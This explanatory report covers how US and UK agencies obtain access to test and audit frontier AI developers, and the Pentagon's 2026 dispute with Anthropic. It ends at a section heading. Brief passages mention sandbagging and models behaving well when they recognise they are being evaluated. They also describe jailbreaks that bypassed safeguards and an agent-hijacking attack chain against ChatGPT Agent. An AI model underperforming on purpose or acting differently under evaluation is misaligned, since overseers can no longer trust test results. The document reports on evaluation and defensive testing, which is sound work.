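# How governments gain access to test and audit frontier AI companies that are also their suppliers and each other's rivals

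## What governments ask AI companies for, and why the companies can refuse

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the policy literature calls these companies developers. Since 2023 governments have tried to examine these models, before public release if possible, because a model that writes good software may also help someone break into a computer network. An evaluation measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An audit checks a company's practices and claims against a stated standard, and it may include evaluations.

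Tests and audits both need evidence that only the developer holds. A government can buy an account and question a released model. Without the developer's help, it cannot obtain an unreleased model, a copy with the safeguards removed, the results of the company's own tests, or the record of how managers decided to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rest on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When developers give more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, the public seldom sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of these writers belong to organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more of them. But their description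 matches the experience of at least one official, Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI safety effort at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023. Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the effort needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the leading companies, but his small team had neither the funding nor the access to do that.

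Governments are in no better position after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator who arrives after an incident and can examine only the system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. To examine anything more, the regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

### Three roles of a developer

An AI developer is both a subject of government tests and a government supplier. In August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Anthropic held a $200 million prototype contract with the Pentagon's digital and AI office, alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later, FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reported that Anthropic was offering federal agencies a year of access to its Claude models for one dollar, and that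 OpenAI and Google had made similar offers.

Government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that the government's view of it could affect its commercial customers and partners. A supplier with this concern has more at stake in a bad test result or a dispute with officials than the value of its federal contracts.

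The developers' third role is as competitors. They race to release models, and each wants to know how the others train their models and how their safeguards work. An evaluator who learns this about one company could leak it to that company's rivals.

Cloud companies rent out the data centres in which developers train and run their models. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all three also developed their own AI models. According to the report, they had obtained shares of the developers' equity and revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

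The sums have since grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it used the capacity. The three companies also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and notes that they can see its pricing and commercial terms. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

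Amazon, which also invests in Anthropic, agreed in early 2026 to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic*. A government that asks Anthropic for technical secrets is therefore asking for information that Anthropic has reason to keep even from its own shareholders and cloud providers.

### Depths of access

Access means whatever an evaluator may use or see: a model, its internals, company documents, staff or premises. The standard terms for its depth come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the inner workings) and white-box access (the whole model, including permission to retrain it). It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training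 data and the developer's own findings. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had received little more than black-box access. Some in the industry thought this was appropriate. Google told European legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The paper calls that claim unsubstantiated.

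Testing a product through its interface (black-box testing) can show whether a customer's ordinary requests will get it to write working attack code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of testing as the necessary minimum for any informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system, works with any system design, and is easy to repeat. Such testing cannot show whether a refusal comes from inability or from a filter, because the tester cannot study the filter and the model separately. Casper and colleagues also note that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that a hidden cue sets off). A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying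 fault.

A reduced-safeguard version removes the first of these obstacles. The developer either supplies a copy that was never trained to refuse or switches off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator can then test how much the model would help an attacker who got past the safeguards. Comparing this version with the ordinary one shows how much protection the safeguards provide. The evaluator still cannot tell whether the model has a dangerous ability that none of the prompts brought out.

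Permission to fine-tune a model lets an evaluator train it further on examples of their own choosing, which may bring out dormant harmful abilities. This helps the evaluator judge whether someone who stole the model, or a customer who paid for a service that allows fine-tuning, could restore abilities that safety training had suppressed. Fine-tuning does not show why the original model behaved well in the tests, which may be because it recognised that it was being tested.

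To do that, an evaluator needs to see the model's reasoning and internals. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this text can help distinguish a model that refused or underperformed from one that reached the limit of its ability. An evaluator can also check for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the model's activations, the numerical states it passes through as it processes an input. In one case, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception reflected awareness that it was being evaluated.

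The evidence that evaluators find more with full white-box access comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed commercial model with that access. Studying one model, however closely, also doesn't reveal what other models the company is running.

Access to documents, staff and premises fills at least part of that gap. A developer keeps many models at once, including unfinished versions, internal research models and special editions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of judging the whole company by an audit of its best-behaved product. A second error, configuration drift, occurs when the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so that the finding no longer applies to the product. Auditors can use decision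 records and interviews to establish whether the company followed its own rule before a given release, but they cannot readily use them to rule out a hidden training run by a company bent on deception. Brundage and colleagues reserve that question for the highest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", which would need tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and which they consider infeasible at present. At their lowest level, which matches the best existing practice, auditors spend a few weeks testing with safeguards that can be switched on or off, see a limited set of documents, and take the company's statements largely on trust.

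Writers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues mostly count it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that uses another company's model and has the usage logs and instructions but cannot see the model's internals. An outsider therefore learns very little from an agreement that promises "grey-box access" unless it lists what the access includes.

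The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly vague. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access as one interpretation. Even the lowest includes the chain of thought and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. The middle level adds fine-tuning, and the highest adds access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that the code leaves room for other interpretations.

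### What access costs a company

Testing before release takes up part of the release schedule. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Taylor describes frontier AI as a process that ships every six months, and four weeks of testing would take up about 15% of that cycle. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot tailor tests to the model or repeat the ones that failed, which weakens their results. During a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ considerably from the one released.

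Companies have most reason to fear leaks, and the risk rises with deeper access. Even a modest form of grey-box access, to log-probabilities (the model's own estimates of how likely each next word is), can let an evaluator work out details of the model's size and architecture. A copy of the model without safeguards would be useful to a criminal. Evaluators who work with several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have already had research secrets stolen.

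A developer can reduce the exposure by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators run their tests through a special interface. It can show documents only in a reading room on its premises, or only to a "clean team", an arrangement used in company mergers in which the people who see confidential material take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues conclude that their middle level is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, based largely on practice in other industries. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried out secure hardware designed to protect both the model and the tests, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

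An adverse finding can oblige a company to postpone a release or rebuild a safeguard, and it can damage the company's reputation if it becomes public. But findings can also help developers. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its American counterpart have found problems that developers then fixed before release. The effect on a company depends largely on who learns of the problem and when. A developer that hears first has time to make repairs, but if it also supplies the government, it has to consider whether the testing agency will tell the purchasing agency.

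Giving access also takes staff time. Employees have to prepare the special versions, assemble the documents, answer questions and supervise the visitors, and those who can do this safely are often busy with the release itself. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a private audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the second, while continuous auditing at the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year, all with "very high uncertainty". These amounts are trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $11.6 billion, more than ten thousand times the price of a million-dollar audit. Delay and secrecy are more plausible reasons for a company of that size to refuse than money alone.

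### Legal routes

Whether a company can refuse depends on how the government seeks access. The simplest way is by agreement. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), works under voluntary agreements that a developer may decline or end.

A government can require evidence from a company as a condition of a contract. Taylor cites cryptography, where NIST has validated products against a federal standard, FIPS 140, since 1995, and so created a market for products that buyers could trust. He wants agencies to demand comparable evidence from AI suppliers, showing which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. A company that dislikes such a condition can decline to sell to the government.

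Developers covered by a statute cannot legally refuse what it requires. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand information and access, and California and New York have passed narrower laws on frontier developers.

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They don't authorize testing, but a government that can halt the supply of a model can ask for tests before letting supply resume. Mint reports, citing the prospectus, that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and that the company disabled both models for all its customers to comply.

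The remaining route is investigation. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies behind the three cloud partnerships to hand over information, including their agreements and the strategic reasons for them. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of an offence.

Stronger legal powers do not necessarily give a government deeper technical access. The 2024 orders covered internal business documents that a voluntary testing agreement might never include, but they were not designed to show what any model could do. An investigator with a legal order may get the documents and still be unable to run the model, whereas a cooperative developer may provide a version with reduced safeguards within days, along with engineers who can explain it.

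### Cooperative and adversarial access

Because "cooperative" and "adversarial" can easily be read as descriptions of mood, this report defines them by whether the government penalises refusal and whether it can use the findings against the company. Access is cooperative when neither is true, adversarial when both are, and mixed when only one is.

A penalty here means a fine, a ban or some other loss that the government imposes because the company refused. Exclusion from all government work would count, as would an official warning to other customers. Failing to win one contract would not count, since any buyer may choose another supplier.

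| Route | Does the government penalise refusal? | Can it use the findings against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No | Depends on the terms, and on what the testing body may pass to other agencies |
| Contract condition | Only if it goes beyond withholding that contract | Yes, when it decides whether to buy or renew |
| Statute | Yes, where the law attaches a sanction | Usually, in enforcement |
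| Export control | Yes, if it keeps or widens the restriction in response | Yes, when it decides whether to lift the restriction |
| Investigation | Yes, if the agency has compulsory powers | Yes, in a later case |

By these tests, the FTC's study of the cloud partnerships was adversarial, although it accused nobody. The companies had to answer, and the FTC said in its announcement that findings from such orders can inform its future actions. Voluntary testing in the United States easily meets the first test for cooperation because developers may decline. Whether it meets the second is harder to settle, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

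## Voluntary testing agreements with the US Commerce Department

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign testing agreements with the US government. Each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" from both companies before and after public release. It would also work with them to study how to measure and reduce risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

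A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two companies' memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not define which models count as "major" or state how long testers would have before release. Because a developer sets its own release date, it largely decides how much time they get.

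The agreements outlasted the change of president in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He called the change a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, stayed largely the same.

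On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as those signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic kept its agreement even though it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part, though it did not count Meta.

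The 2026 terms put more weight on national security. NIST said one of their purposes was to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the state of international competition. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Any resulting product improvements by companies remain voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails.

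### Protection for trade secrets

NIST's announcements summarised the agreements without mentioning confidentiality terms, but general law gives companies some protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a competitor could not get Google's test results simply by requesting them from CAISI. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. Neither law does much for a company worried about other parts of the government, and NIST states that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests.

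CAISI uses a more formal contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), with some other partners. A CRADA lets a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together, and the statute governing it forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets that the partner supplies. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, and the non-profit OpenMined both have CRADAs with CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes OpenMined's task as finding ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. The secure hardware that Anthropic and AISI tried out has a similar purpose.

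CAISI, which tests developers' unreleased models, has also agreed to help one of their customers. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's AI platform. NIST has not announced that pre-release test results go to government buyers.

### One evaluation from delivery to publication

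The most fully documented American test is of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that OpenAI gave the US and British institutes access for a limited period before the release. The version they received often made errors when calling software tools or formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from them. They warned that a version better tuned for using tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version.

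NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers also "frequently" deliver versions with reduced safeguards for national security tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, for the British institute, the company supplied prototypes of its safeguards and models without certain guardrails, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The document does not mention a similar arrangement for CAISI.

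The institutes then tested o1 in three fields: cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development. In some tests the model answered questions, in others it worked as an agent with software tools, and in others a scientist watched it work. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Under the current agreements, CAISI gets this kind of help through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts it convenes from several agencies. In classified tests, these experts can use secret material, which they may need to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

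o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of the other models tested. NIST cautioned that small differences like this one, which amounts to four challenges, may fall within the margin of error. The British institute used a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, while the best comparison model solved 46%. The two institutes tested o1 in the same weeks but got opposite results on whether it was better at hacking than the best comparison model. In a test of improving other AI models, o1 averaged 48% of the best human improvement, one point below the best comparison model.

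Both institutes gave their findings to OpenAI before the release, but NIST did not report whether OpenAI changed anything in response. ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can operate websites for its user, provides better evidence that feedback leads to repairs. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, and CAISI later attacked the released product. It found two new software flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions divert the model from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

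The institutes published a summary of the o1 tests on 18 December, thirteen days after the model's release, along with a technical report of more than 30 pages (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute withheld its biology findings. In the summary, NIST gave the best competing score on each test without naming the model that achieved it, so readers could compare o1 with its rivals but could not use the summary to rank OpenAI against Anthropic.

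A month earlier, the same two institutes had published less flattering results from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute, which used both public and private jailbreaks, found that testers could "routinely" get around them. NIST added that other AI systems had the same weakness and that a company may have further defences. Anthropic continued to cooperate after its own government publicly reported that its safeguards could be bypassed.

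### Reports on Chinese models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, so CAISI can download and test them without asking the company. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and CAISI published its first report on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 public and private benchmarks, or standard tests.

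The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates".

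The 1 May report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), is more restrained and explains more of its method. CAISI estimates that the model is about eight months behind the American frontier, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to its results and scaled them so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with an uncertainty of just under 30 points. Opus therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 about twelve times.

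The results on the nine individual benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
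| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks. It leads on four of the other six and trails by at most five points on the rest. DeepSeek left the first three out of its own report, in which V4 appears roughly level with American models released two months earlier. Because CAISI weights its five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each here, the first three would carry half the total weight across these nine benchmarks. The eight-month gap therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts those three.

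There are good reasons to trust these scores. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so a developer can't easily train a model on the answers. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. The hacking score is weaker evidence, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

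### Does the record favour American companies?

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of models that remained unreleased. Few of the results are public. The publications NIST listed in June 2026 include evaluations of two American models, both from late 2024, and two reports on DeepSeek. News about later work with American developers came mostly from the companies. When CAISI and its British counterpart found security problems at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced this in three short paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' blogs for details.

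This imbalance is partly innocent, because the president's plan requires reports on Chinese models and CAISI can test them without an agreement. But unlike DeepSeek, an American developer can respond to an embarrassing report by ending its agreement, and CAISI could then lose access to the developer's next unreleased model.

The DeepSeek reports don't look rigged either. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and NIST listed that among its key findings. Both reports also include American models for comparison, so the public can see their capability scores.

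The bias affects what the public learns about safeguards. The 2025 DeepSeek report found that American models answered just 8% of malicious requests made with one common jailbreaking technique. Someone who reads only that report could conclude that these models resist jailbreaks well in general. That same year, according to OpenAI, British testers with deep access submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI has published no comparable study of a recent American model, so its publications offer little evidence of how well American safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.

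### Money and staff

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million.

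Despite its small size, CAISI has a reputation for some of the best technical talent in Washington. But Transformer points out that the system cards (the documents developers publish about a model's testing) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This may mean that CAISI found fewer vulnerabilities, but developers choose what to include in system cards and may have left out problems that CAISI found.

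A testing office needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. In April 2026, the administration chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but lost the post four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes this to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

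Competitors could fairly object to a director with a stake in one of them, because the director would see everyone's unreleased models. Burns had dealt with the financial conflict before he started. Some officials thought the White House acted because of its feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and Christiano did not lose his post over his past at OpenAI. Other researchers at developers now have reason to hesitate before giving up shares for a government job that may last less than a week.

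Chris Fall replaced Burns and announced the May agreements. He resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent director since. The head of NIST is acting director.

### Orders from the White House

On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link to the May announcement led to an error page, and later to CAISI's own site. The Hindustan Times report cited people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI testing. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

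In June the same officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the new Executive Order 14409. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security concerns to carry more weight in model testing. Other officials resented this because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued testing, but the results stayed inside the government.

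OpenAI sided with CAISI. It discussed with officials how to preserve the centre's power and publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised CAISI's technical skill and its relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because the centre can recommend changes but cannot hold up a release, while security officials might delay a model they judged too risky.

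According to Transformer, CAISI played only a minor part in that summer's decisions on export controls for Anthropic's models and on the release of GPT-5.6, although it appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline. No federal agency or developer is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In September President Trump decided that the government should call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by the end of the month NIST had retitled its AI web page *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

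Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, developed under its CRADA with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. The benchmark is useful, but it came from a private company and does not replace the government's own assessments of particular models before release.

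### Closer to the president

On 8 November 2026, AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two anonymous former government officials and did not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told AP that the White House might politicise decisions about cyber attacks or biological weapons, or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also saw a wider push to treat model safety as a national security issue, which requires secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection and civil rights. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

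The second view has some merit, because an office with no legal powers has to rely on persuasion, and that is easier with direct access to decision-makers. In June, CAISI was formally independent but had little effect on the decisions that mattered. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and Transformer lists such links among the reasons AISI has more influence than CAISI.

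But the White House had already used its influence over the centre three times in 2026, to remove a director, delete an announcement and stop the reports. Each time, the public learned less or the centre lost experience. When AP wrote in November, the centre still had no permanent director, was still not publishing its research, and had an allocation of $10 million. The evidence so far favours the critics, though a larger budget or a return to publication would be a reason to reconsider.

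In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. AP did not say that the centre reports to this body. But if test results do reach the White House, they will be closer to officials who can investigate a developer or decline to buy from it, and developers may become more careful about what they volunteer.

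### Bills to give the centre a legal basis

The centre has no statute, so an administration can change its duties or close it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on in late June 2026, would write the centre's current role into law. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted to authorise far more money, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority.

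A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private model auditors. As of July, its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not yet introduced it. Most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, which all but ended its chances in the current Congress, although parts of it could return after the November elections. AP's November account mentions no new statute. As Transformer describes the two texts, neither would require a developer to give the centre a model to test.

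## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a supplier

A government that buys AI can pressure a developer even without a law on testing. It can end a contract, keep a model off its networks and tell its other suppliers to avoid the company. The Pentagon tried all three on Anthropic in 2026. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not whether officials could test it, but the lawsuits that followed made public an unusually detailed account of how a government tests a model it buys.

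### The 2025 contracts

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into use across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI held contracts with the same office that summer, so the Pentagon could do without one supplier. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, since $200 million was about a day and a half of its sales by the second quarter of 2026. The Pentagon's main leverage came from the thousands of other companies that sell to the military, many of which might also buy Claude.

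The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on looser terms than commercial customers had. Anthropic allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in place.

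### The demand and the designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

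Over the winter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

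At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have prevented a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts office. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

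Agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders.

The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

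More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, as a party to the litigation, estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A court suspended the measures on 26 March, before the estimate could be tested.

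### Two statutes and two results

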